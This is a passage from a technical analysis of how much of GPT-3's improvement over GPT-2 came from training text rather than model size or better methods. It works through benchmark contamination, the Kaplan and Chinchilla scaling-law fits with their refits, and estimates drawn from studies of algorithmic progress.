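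The kind of text used for training is harder to rule out as an explanation for GPT-3's gains over GPT-2. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and two collections of books made up 16% of GPT-3's training mixture, whereas WebText, GPT-2's training set, consisted of web pages. GPT-3 may do better on LAMBADA because it learned from more fiction, in which case a larger WebText wouldn't have had the same effect. The same problem applies to Natural Questions, which draws on Wikipedia, a source included in GPT-3's mixture but not in WebText.

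Test questions may also have leaked into the training text. A bug stopped OpenAI from removing all the overlaps it had found in GPT-3's corpus, and retraining would have cost too much. The effect seems slight on LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues found that a substantial part of the test was in GPT-3's training data, but the score on the uncontaminated questions was within 0.5% of the score on the full test. Dropping every question that overlapped with GPT-2's training text lowered that model's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

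The gain on Winograd is more doubtful. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 17 more of the 273 questions correctly than the largest GPT-2, but 132 of the questions were in GPT-3's training text in some form. Radford and colleagues found text in WebText that revealed the answer to only one. Leakage and luck could together account for a good part of the gain.

### GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2

GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2 are the best-matched pair in the series, but they have no test score in common. They are almost the same size, and GPT-1 was trained on books while GPT-2 was trained on web pages.

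In the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues reported results after further training on labelled examples of each task. In the GPT-2 paper, they tested the models without this training, which they left for later work, so the two papers' task results aren't comparable. The published losses aren't comparable either.

OpenAI published the weights of both models, so anyone could test them side by side, but the result would depend heavily on the test text. LAMBADA is unsuitable because its passages come from the same collection of novels that GPT-1 trained on. Other fiction would favour GPT-1, and web pages would favour GPT-2. Whatever the test text, the comparison could not separate the effect of eight times more training text from the effects of OpenAI's changes to the architecture and settings and an unknown difference in training length.

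### How much of the gain came without a larger model

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both trained at about 120 million and 760 million parameters. These four runs can separate the effect of model size from the effect of text, if "text" means everything that changed between the families. On LAMBADA, the loss falls from 3.56 for the 120-million GPT-2 to 1.88 for the 760-million GPT-3, a gain of 1.68 nats. Enlarging the model accounts for 1.17 nats (70%) of this gain on GPT-2's text and 1.05 nats (62%) on GPT-3's. The two estimates are close because the effects of size and text nearly add up. The sixfold increase in size, with the compute that goes with it, reduced the loss roughly twice as much as the change of family.

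The gain from the largest GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 can be divided in only one order, with the new text and training recipe first and scale second. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 is close in size to the largest GPT-2, so comparing them shows what the new text and recipe achieved at the old size. The rest of the gain came with scaling up.

| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Share of the gain at about equal size |
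|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy, GPT-2 unfiltered | 52.7% | 63.6% | 76.2% | 46% |
| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 39% |
| Winograd | 70.7% | 76.9% | 88.3% | 35% |
| Natural Questions, with examples in the input | 4.1% | 9.7% | 29.9% | 22% |

Using GPT-2's filtered LAMBADA score would cut the first share from 46% to 3%. The CoQA comparison has a similar weakness, because OpenAI generated GPT-2's answers by picking the most likely word at each step but compared four candidate answers at once for GPT-3. The shares also slightly understate the effect of changing family, because the GPT-3 model in the middle column is a little smaller than GPT-2.

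These comparisons can narrow the share of the gain from the change in text and recipe only to between about a fifth and a half, when that change is made first. The rest came with more parameters and more compute, whose effects cannot be separated using the released models.

On the Penn Treebank, by contrast, size alone could seem to explain the gains. Brown and colleagues reported this benchmark only for the largest GPT-3, whose loss was 0.56 nats lower than GPT-2's. Parameters doubled nearly seven times between the two, so the loss fell by an average of about 0.08 nats per doubling. This continues a smooth decline within the GPT-2 family, where the gain per doubling fell from 0.21 to 0.14 to 0.12 nats. However, the later doublings might have helped less if the models had been trained on GPT-2's training text.

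Measuring the gain from model size first, and then the gain from the new text, would require a 175-billion-parameter model trained on WebText, which OpenAI didn't train. The new text might improve a model that size more than a 1.3-billion-parameter one, because the larger model could overfit WebText.

One of OpenAI's decisions suggests it expected larger models to make better use of more varied text. According to Brown and colleagues, OpenAI filtered most foreign-language pages out of the web text it collected for GPT-2 because of concerns about the model's capacity, then let more of them in for GPT-3. Foreign-language text made up 7% of the words in GPT-3's training data.

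## Splitting the gain with fitted scaling laws

A fitted scaling law can estimate how well a 175-billion-parameter model would have done if trained on GPT-2's text. Researchers train many smaller models, record their losses, and choose a formula's constants to match those losses. The formula then predicts the loss for any model size and amount of text, including combinations nobody trained.

Most of the literature uses one of two formulas, published by OpenAI in 2020 and by DeepMind in 2022. Both predict loss from the number of parameters, N, and a quantity of text, D. The two teams measured D differently, which explains much of their disagreement.

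The calculations below use round numbers. N rises 117-fold, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, and D rises 30-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 300 billion.

### The Kaplan formula

Kaplan and colleagues proposed:

L = [ (Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D ]^αD

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" fits four constants: αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ and Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³. The exponents αN and αD set how fast the loss falls as the model or the text grows. Nc and Dc set the overall level of the loss, but they change with the tokenizer and so have no meaning of their own.

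The first term in the brackets measures the shortage of parameters, and the second measures the shortage of text. If text is unlimited, the second term vanishes and the loss is (Nc/N)^0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. If model size is unlimited, the first term vanishes and doubling the text multiplies the loss by 0.93. When both are limited, the larger term dominates the sum, so shrinking the smaller one lowers the loss only slightly.

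D here means distinct tokens. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on subsets of WebText2, the smallest about a thousandth of the whole, and stopped each run when its loss on held-out text stopped falling. A model could train on a small subset many times. The formula therefore predicts how well a model does when it trains on a fixed amount of text until more training no longer improves its held-out loss.

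Kaplan and colleagues chose the shape of the formula before fitting it, using three principles:

- A change of tokenizer should only rescale the loss.
- The formula should reduce to a simple power law when either the model or the text is unlimited.
- The effect of limited text should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is very large.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says that the third principle behind its formula has much weaker support than the others. It also notes that a more symmetrical formula was possible, with one more constant. The way model size and text interact in the formula is therefore partly a choice rather than purely a result of the data, although the paper reports an excellent fit except for the smallest subsets.

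### GPT-2 to GPT-3 under the Kaplan formula

For GPT-2, Nc/N is 6.4 × 10¹³ divided by 1.5 × 10⁹, or about 42,700. Raising that to the power 0.076/0.103, about 0.738, gives a size term of 2,608. The text term is 1.8 × 10¹³ divided by 10¹⁰, or 1,800. Their sum is 4,408, which raised to the power 0.103 gives a loss of 2.373 nats. The same steps give the other three combinations.

| Model and text | Size term | Text term | Sum | Predicted loss |
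|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 2,608 | 1,800 | 4,408 | 2.373 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2,608 | 60 | 2,668 | 2.254 |
| 175 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 78 | 1,800 | 1,878 | 2.174 |
| 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 78 | 60 | 138 | 1.661 |

The loss falls by 0.712 nats in total. Adding the text first lowers it by 0.120 nats, or 17% of the total, while adding the text last lowers it by 0.513 nats, or 72%. The Shapley value, which averages the text's share over the two orders, is 44%.

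The spread is so wide because GPT-2 was short of both parameters and text, in nearly equal measure.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted the two limiting power laws separately and got slightly different values (αN = 0.076, αD = 0.095, Nc = 8.8 × 10¹³, Dc = 5.4 × 10¹³). With those, text accounts for 18% of the gain if it is counted first, 76% if it is counted last and 47% on average. Setting D to the estimated number of tokens the two models were actually trained on, 9.5 billion and 240 billion, moves the shares by about one percentage point.

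The 17% may still be slightly too high for GPT-2 as OpenAI trained it. The formula describes a model that trains until its held-out loss stops falling. For a model of GPT-2's size trained that way, unlimited text would have lowered the loss by 0.125 nats. But GPT-2 underfit WebText, so unlimited text would probably have lowered its loss by less.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the formula that Ho and colleagues later started from:

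L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The Chinchilla law is named after the model DeepMind trained to test its advice on how to allocate compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

The three terms come from splitting a model's error into three parts. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters, compared with a perfect predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss of the actual model, compared with the best one of its size, because it trained for a limited number of steps on limited text.

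The last term combines the effects of too little text and too little training. Every model in the fit made less than one full pass through its text, so D counts both the distinct tokens and the tokens processed. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the term's form with optimisation theory, in which the error left after D examples shrinks no faster than 1/D^½, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

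They assumed, following that theory, that the third term depends only on D. The formula therefore excludes any interaction between size and tokens, so the fit could not have revealed one.

The paper gives the constants in rounded form, and the rounding matters. The unrounded law, which survives in comments in the paper's source files, is:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The paper rounds the last exponent to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large.

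### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. DeepMind hadn't released the individual results, so they recovered them from a figure. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour, which is accurate to about 0.01. That gave 245 runs. They left out five that had very little text for their size and very high losses, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

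L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The new constants describe the recovered runs much better than the published ones. Most of the gap came from rounding in the published constants, but a significant difference remained with the unrounded ones. One of the original paper's lead authors has since explained the remaining difference. DeepMind's fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps hardly reduce the misfit. The team had averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made each improvement look so small that the program stopped too early.

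The early stop also explains a confidence interval that Besiroglu and colleagues had found implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

The refit also removed a contradiction within the original paper. The original formula implied that compute was best used at about 70 training tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refitted formula gives about 20.

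### GPT-2 to GPT-3 under the Chinchilla formula

In the refitted law, the size term for a model with 1.5 billion parameters is 482.01 / (1.5 billion)^0.3478, or about 0.310 nats. The token term for 10 billion training tokens, which uses an exponent of 0.3658, is about 0.458 nats.

| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.314 | 0.310 |
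| Size term, 175 billion parameters | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Token term, 10 billion tokens | 0.581 | 0.458 |
| Token term, 300 billion tokens | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Fall in loss from size | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Fall in loss from tokens | 0.361 | 0.326 |
| Tokens' share of the fall | 59% | 57% |

Because the terms add, the order in which the factors are counted doesn't affect the split when the gain is measured in loss. When it is measured in perplexity, tokens account for 63% of the gain in the refit if counted first and 49% if counted last.

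The tokens' share of the gain also varies much less than the fitted constants. B is 411 in the original fit, 2,085 in the refit, and 12,530 in another fit by Besiroglu and colleagues that keeps the five unusual runs. Its standard error in the refit is 1,293, more than half its value. But a larger B with a steeper exponent β gives similar losses over the range of the data. Tokens account for 54% of the gain in the fit that keeps the five runs and 62% with the paper's rounded constants.

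The 57% to 59% estimate is doubtful because it assumes that GPT-2 processed only 10 billion tokens, or one pass through WebText. GPT-2 probably made between 10 and 40 passes. The formula has no term for repetition, since none of DeepMind's models trained on their full dataset more than once, but we can see how the estimate changes if every repeat counts as new text.

| Passes GPT-2 made over its text | Tokens processed | Tokens' share, original constants | Tokens' share, refit |
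|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 59% | 57% |
| 10 | 100 billion | 24% | 21% |
| 20 | 200 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | 300 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 400 billion | −7% | −6% |

At 40 passes the share is negative, because GPT-3 would have processed fewer tokens than GPT-2. Repeated text improves a model less than new text, so counting repeats in full makes the share too low. Ignoring repeats gives the 57% to 59%, which is too high because GPT-2's held-out loss was still falling as it trained on repeated text. The true share is somewhere between the two, but the formula can't determine where.

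Tokens can account for a small share of the gain on average and still be in short supply by the end. Under the refitted law, doubling GPT-3's tokens would have lowered its loss by about 0.030 nats, compared with 0.013 for doubling its parameters, which would have taken the same extra compute. For a GPT-2 that had made ten passes over its training text, doubling the parameters would have helped more, lowering the loss by 0.066 nats compared with 0.044 for doubling the tokens. OpenAI seems to have had good reason to enlarge the model, but to have gone too far. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should process around 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 did.

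### Why the two laws disagree

The two laws give different answers mainly because they describe different hypothetical runs. For a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the older WebText data, the Kaplan formula assumes as many passes over the text as improve the loss, and predicts a loss of 2.17. The refitted Chinchilla formula assumes a single pass of 10 billion tokens and predicts a loss of 2.33. Stopping after one pass also cuts the compute to a thirtieth. The Chinchilla formula divides the gain between parameters and tokens processed, the two factors that make up compute, and has no separate term for distinct text.

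Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula of this second kind too. It covers models with practically unlimited text, and it predicts loss from the number of parameters and the number of training steps:

L = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76

Here Nc is 6.5 × 10¹³, Sc is 2,100, and S is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for batch size. If GPT-2 trained for 250,000 steps, the default in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the size term falls from 2.28 for GPT-2 to 1.58 for GPT-3. The training term rises from about 0.12 to 0.19, because GPT-3 made only about 94,000 updates, on larger batches. The predicted loss falls by 0.62 nats, and the larger model accounts for all of it. The result is rough, since Kaplan and colleagues had little confidence in their batch-size adjustment at losses far from those they had tested. Still, their two formulas put the share of the gain from data between below zero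 and 72%, depending on what "data" means and which factor is counted first.

In the Kaplan formula, extra text helps a large model far more than a small one, while in the Chinchilla formula it helps both equally. Neither team tested this near GPT-3's size. The Chinchilla runs favour some interaction between model size and text. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other models with the same compute. A 175-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens would have only 0.06 tokens per parameter, so its real loss after a single pass would probably be well above the predicted 2.33. That would raise the tokens' share of the gain above 57% when they are added after the model is enlarged.

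Two formulas can fit the same runs almost equally well and still split the gain very differently. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 models trained on computer code with the Chinchilla formula and with a newer one, Farseer, in which the exponent on D depends on the size of the model. The average errors were 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the Chinchilla formula attributes 75% of the fall in loss to tokens, whether they are increased before or after model size. Farseer attributes 38% to tokens if they are increased first and 10% if they are increased last, so the interaction runs in the opposite direction from Kaplan's. These percentages are weak evidence about GPT-3 itself, because the constants were fitted to code and 175 billion parameters is a long extrapolation for a formula with so many exponents.

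**Learning-rate schedules.** The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Both teams lowered it gradually during training, and a model reaches its best loss only when the rate has become small. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length, about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their runs. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that a model partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than it would reach in a shorter run with its own schedule. They found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly hurts performance.

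This makes short training look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to recommend training larger models on fewer tokens. They tested that advice by training two models with 10²¹ operations each. The model sized by Kaplan's rule had 4.74 billion parameters and trained on about 35 billion tokens. The model sized by Hoffmann's rule had 2.80 billion parameters and trained on about 60 billion tokens, and it finished with a lower loss.

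The effect on the Kaplan formula for distinct text is less certain. Models trained on small subsets stop early, while the learning rate is still high, so their losses may be too high. If so, the formula overstates the benefit of extra text, and the 72% is too large. But Kaplan and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference to models trained to convergence.

**Extrapolation.** The Kaplan runs stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, which puts GPT-2 at the upper edge of their range. GPT-3 exceeds those limits by a factor of 117 in parameters and 13 in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at or before the point where their formulas for compute and for text contradict each other, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (give or take a factor of ten) and a loss of 1.7 nats. GPT-3 is near that point, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days of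 compute and a loss of 1.66 nats according to the formula.

The Chinchilla runs cover GPT-3's 300 billion tokens but stop at 16 billion parameters, so reaching GPT-3's size still requires an 11-fold extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results as models grew, and they warned that projections from small models differ from those from larger ones.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts once models become very large. It explains this by splitting the loss into three parts. Only one part shrinks steadily with size, and that part makes up less of the total as models grow. If this is right, both formulas overstate the gain from growing to 175 billion parameters, which would change the split. But Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power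 law in their largest GPT-3 models.

Each set of constants is specific to one body of text and one tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues used WebText2, while Hoffmann and colleagues used MassiveText, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code. That is why the Kaplan formula can predict a loss of 1.66 for GPT-3, below the refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on C4, a web corpus, and on code from GitHub. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on GitHub, against 0.49 on MassiveText with the same method. Other teams have found larger differences. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists estimates from the Chinese company DeepSeek: 0.45 and 0.52 for two versions of its own corpus, and 0.58 for an imitation of WebText2. The last estimate is about a third of the way from DeepMind's 0.49 to Kaplan's 0.73,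 so the text may explain part of the disagreement between the two laws, and the rest must come from method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* also reports systematic biases in the method behind these estimates, which fits a parabola to the losses of models of different sizes at equal compute.

Both formulas assume that new tokens are the same kind of text as the old ones, so they don't account for the change in training data between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI added filtered Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia.

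### How well the Chinchilla fit has held up

Recent studies have mostly confirmed Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text, but they give less support to the Chinchilla formula for the loss, which a split of the gain depends on.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous. The counts in DeepMind's table differ from a standard formula's results for the same architectures by 7% on average and up to 15%. Refitting the law with each of three possible sets of counts barely changed the constants, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

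They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number did not change the exponents. Adding or subtracting a fixed number changed the fit far more. As the shift went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, the size exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, because a shift of 40 million is large for the smallest models but negligible for the largest. The exponent and constant for tokens showed no trend.

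This kind of error is realistic, since it arises whenever researchers disagree about whether to count the embeddings as parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues cite two explanations for the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. Pearce and Song found in 2024 that counting the embeddings raised α from 0.135 to 0.366, and they attributed much of the gap to this choice. Porian and colleagues attributed the gap to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and how carefully the optimiser is tuned for each model size. A wrong α matters more for GPT-3 than it did for DeepMind's purposes, because the GPT-3 prediction uses α to extrapolate from 16 billion parameters to 175 billion.

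*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) re-examined the 245 recovered runs and called the two-variable Chinchilla fit "relatively poor". Flexible statistical methods with no fixed formula better predicted the losses of runs left out of the fit. The paper's own fit of the formula gave nearly the same constants as the 2024 refit, and a token share of 56%. If the formula were right, β would be the same for every model size. When the effect of tokens was fitted separately for each size, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41 excluding two extreme values.

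So the effect of tokens seems to depend on model size, which the formula doesn't capture. But this barely changes the advice on how to use compute. With their methods, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.48, against 0.51 from the formula. Any fit that finds the right balance between size and tokens will give good advice near that balance, even if it is wrong about a huge model trained on hardly any text.

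*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) got a different exponent from the same data by using a formula that treats the network's width and depth separately instead of using a single parameter count. Its β of 0.34 ± 0.01 lies between the original 0.285 and the refitted 0.366. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits several formulas, including Kaplan's and Chinchilla's, to the same runs. It argues that a law extrapolates reliably only if its runs cover a wide range of tokens per parameter. DeepMind's runs included very few at the low ratios that matter here, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to drop those to get a good fit.

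### What range is defensible

Of the two formulas, only Kaplan's applies to distinct text, and it gives a range of about 17% to 72%. The lower end is firmer because it concerns a model of GPT-2's size, which Kaplan and colleagues did train. According to the formula, such a model gains little from more than a few tens of billions of tokens. The two likely sources of error in this estimate, the learning-rate schedule and GPT-2's unfinished training, would both make it smaller.

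The upper end extrapolates far beyond the fitted runs, to a 175-billion-parameter model trained on WebText until it stops improving, so it could be wrong by a lot in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues used a fixed amount of dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, and said that better methods might change their results. If a large model could learn more from the old text than theirs did, less of the gain would be due to the new text.

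The Chinchilla formula attributes between none and about a quarter of the gain to tokens processed, if GPT-2 made 10 to 40 passes over its text and repeated tokens count as much as new ones. Repeated tokens contribute less, so the share should be somewhat higher. The common claim that data drove more than half of the gain relies on estimates of 57% to 59%, which incorrectly assume that GPT-2 read its text only once.

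The Shapley value of 44% for distinct text averages a fairly solid estimate with a speculative one, which makes the average speculative too. The two estimates are more useful separately. Giving GPT-2 thirty times more text of the same kind, without enlarging the model, would probably have achieved less than a fifth of the fall in loss. Withholding that text from the larger model would have removed a much larger share of the fall, perhaps most of it.

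## Estimates from studies of algorithmic progress

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues each fitted a scaling law to models they had trained themselves. Studies of algorithmic progress use models that many laboratories built over a decade, and they add each model's publication date to the law as a variable. The date stands in for everything that improved apart from scale, such as architectures and optimisers. This lets researchers estimate how much of a gain came from more parameters, more text and better methods.

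Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the gain from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 and to GPT-3 came from more text, and how much from more compute and larger models. They attributed between 30% and 46% of the gain to more text, depending on the endpoint and the version of the paper. OpenAI didn't build the 2018 transformer, so these aren't gains from one GPT model to the next.

### Two ways to measure better methods

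A method has improved if it reaches the same performance with less compute. The direct way to measure this is to run old and new methods side by side. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Such a comparison covers only the methods that someone rebuilds.

The statistical method fits a formula to published results. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) introduced it for image models, combining a scaling law with Shapley values to divide the gains among algorithms, compute and data. In Ho and colleagues' summary of the results, better algorithms explained 25–70% of the gains, more compute 30–55% and more data 10–30%. Most of the algorithmic progress saved compute rather than data, and the compute needed to reach a given performance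 halved about every nine months.

### How Ho and colleagues fitted their law

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. Each had a published perplexity on the Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had the perplexity, date, parameter count and training text size needed for the fit. To stop a few papers from dominating, the main analysis kept at most three models from each, which removed roughly 50 more.

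Their law is the Chinchilla formula with a yearly improvement attached to each term:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a × years) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The formula leaves out E, the irreducible loss, because it could not be estimated well from the study's data.

Each term shrinks over the years as if the model had more parameters, or more text, than it really had. Ho and colleagues call these hypothetical amounts effective parameters and effective data. For text, their March 2024 preprint estimated b at 0.036 and β at 0.040, so a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the text by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. For size, a is 0.004 and α is 0.068, so a year is equivalent to only about 6% more parameters. Nearly all the measured improvement in methods therefore appears in the text term. The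 imbalance is larger in the version published at NeurIPS later that year, where a year is equivalent to about 3.5 times as much text and practically no extra parameters.

Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two factors multiply. In the preprint, their product is about 2.6 per year, which means the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a similar figure of 8.4 months.

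They chose this formula from 15 candidates, each fitted with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large constants. They compared the 90 combinations using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a formula to all models but one, predicts the missing model's loss, and repeats this for each model. In the chosen formula, only A and B differ between test collections. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

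The average squared error of those predictions was about 0.047, so a typical prediction missed by about 0.22 nats. By comparison, GPT-3's gain over GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank was 0.56 nats. Averaging over many models makes the overall trend more certain than any one prediction, but the fit is imprecise for a single step between two models.

### The shares they published

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the predicted fall in perplexity among parameters, text and efficiency. Their table has three kinds of starting point: a 2012 recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time; a 2016 LSTM, a more capable recurrent design; and a 2018 transformer by Baevski and Auli, the earliest in the dataset that was built only to predict the next token, as the GPT models were. The table below adds together parameter efficiency and data efficiency, which the preprint listed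 separately.

| Start and end | Parameters, preprint | Text, preprint | Efficiency, preprint | Parameters, NeurIPS | Text, NeurIPS | Efficiency, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| 2016 LSTM to GPT-2 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 72.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% |
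| 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-2 | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |

The two versions are easy to confuse because 56.8% is the parameter share for GPT-3 in the preprint and for GPT-2 in the NeurIPS paper. The newer figures should take precedence because Ho and colleagues had rechecked their data and corrected errors. They describe the resulting changes as well within their earlier uncertainty, but the changes lowered the share credited to text in every row above, by between 5 and 12 percentage points.

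The starting model affects the estimated share from text even more than the version of the paper does. In the NeurIPS figures, text accounts for 16% of the gain from the LSTM to GPT-2 but 38% of the gain from the transformer to GPT-2, although both comparisons end with the same model trained on the same corpus.

Neither version gives confidence intervals for the shares. The NeurIPS caption says the shares rest on point estimates and are "for illustrative purposes only". They divide a fall in perplexity predicted by the fitted law, so any other model with GPT-2's parameter count, corpus size and date would get the same shares, whatever its measured perplexity. The table dates GPT-3 to 2021, although OpenAI published it in 2020. If the calculation used 2021, it credited better methods with most of an extra year of progress.

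According to the paper's summary, 60–95% of performance gains came from scaling compute and 5–40% from algorithms. "Compute" here includes text, so the 60–95% figure is not evidence that compute mattered more than text. For the step from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2, the 95% consists of 56.8% for parameters and 38.2% for text.

### A rough figure for GPT-2 to GPT-3

No row covers GPT-2 to GPT-3, and subtracting rows doesn't give one because each row's percentages are of a different total. The fitted constants still allow a rough estimate. In the NeurIPS version, α is 0.083 and β is 0.030. Raising parameters 117-fold shrinks the size term by about 33%. Raising text 30-fold shrinks the text term by about 10%, and the year and a quarter between the two models shrinks it by another 5%.

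The split also depends on how large the text and parameter terms were at GPT-2, which can't be determined from the published constants. If they were equal, parameters would account for about 70% of the fall in loss, text for 20% and efficiency for 10%. Text's share would be about 31% if its term were twice as large as the parameter term, and about 12% if it were half as large. With the preprint's constants and equal terms, text's share would be 28%.

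These estimates run from about 12% to 31%, overlapping only the lower end of the Kaplan formula's 17% to 72%. Most of what made the Kaplan range so wide is absent here because the two terms add, as they do in the Chinchilla formula.

The exponents are also much smaller than Chinchilla's. Ho and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, close to Kaplan's −0.048. They think it's hard to distinguish Kaplan's law from Chinchilla's with their data, because about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, and the two laws have similar slopes in the upper part of that range. GPT-2 falls within the range, but GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 30 times the top of it. They warn that their constants aren't reliable enough to give strong guidance on how to divide compute between model size and text, so dividing the gain using the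 same constants calls for the same caution.

### Size, text and date rise together

The date can stand in for better methods only if models of the same date differ in scale. If every laboratory instead used ten times more text each year, the text term would shrink each year by a factor that depends only on the sum 2.3β + b, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. With β at 0.030 and b at 0.038, the sum is 0.107. Setting β to 0.0465 and b to zero gives the same sum, and so the same predicted loss for every model in the dataset. No amount of such data could show whether methods improved quickly, as the first pair of constants implies, or didn't improve at all and the whole gain came from more text, as the second implies.

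If text, model size and date all increase together, their effects are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Here it is a matter of degree, because laboratories didn't move in step. The ratio of text to parameters varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset, which helps to separate the effect of text from that of size. Including the date also improves predictions. Without it, the error rises from about 0.047 to 0.063, or to 0.057 if transformers have their own exponents. But Ho and colleagues list the overlap between scaling and new methods as a limitation that can make the contributions hard to disentangle.

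The fit is especially poor at showing whether progress from better methods belongs in the size term or the text term. Ho and colleagues refitted the law to 1,000 random resamples of their data, and resamples that gave faster progress in the size term gave slower progress in the text term. The combined yearly rate was positive in 94.9% of the resamples, which supports some progress, but neither term's rate was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

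One candidate formula allows progress only in the text term and has an error of 0.0467. Another allows it only in the size term and has an error of 0.0461. The chosen formula allows both and has an error of 0.0468. All three predict almost equally well, but they imply different things about how efficiently models used text. Ho and colleagues published shares only for the chosen formula.

The time for compute requirements to halve is also less certain than the preprint suggested. The preprint gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. In the NeurIPS version, the preferred formula gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and pooling the different formulas gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The abstract rounds this to about eight months with a 90% interval of 2 to 22, but the body of the paper labels the same interval 95%. The preprint pooled only the ten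 best-scoring combinations of formula and penalty, and several of these used the same formula, so its range understated the disagreement between formulas.

When Ho and colleagues checked the halving time, they got 5.4 months after restoring the irreducible loss, 5.5 months after allowing for vocabulary size and 4.5 months after modelling the similarity among results from the same paper. These checks support the claim that the needed compute fell quickly. They don't test the shares for text and parameters, which could change a lot without changing the halving time.

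### Which text counts

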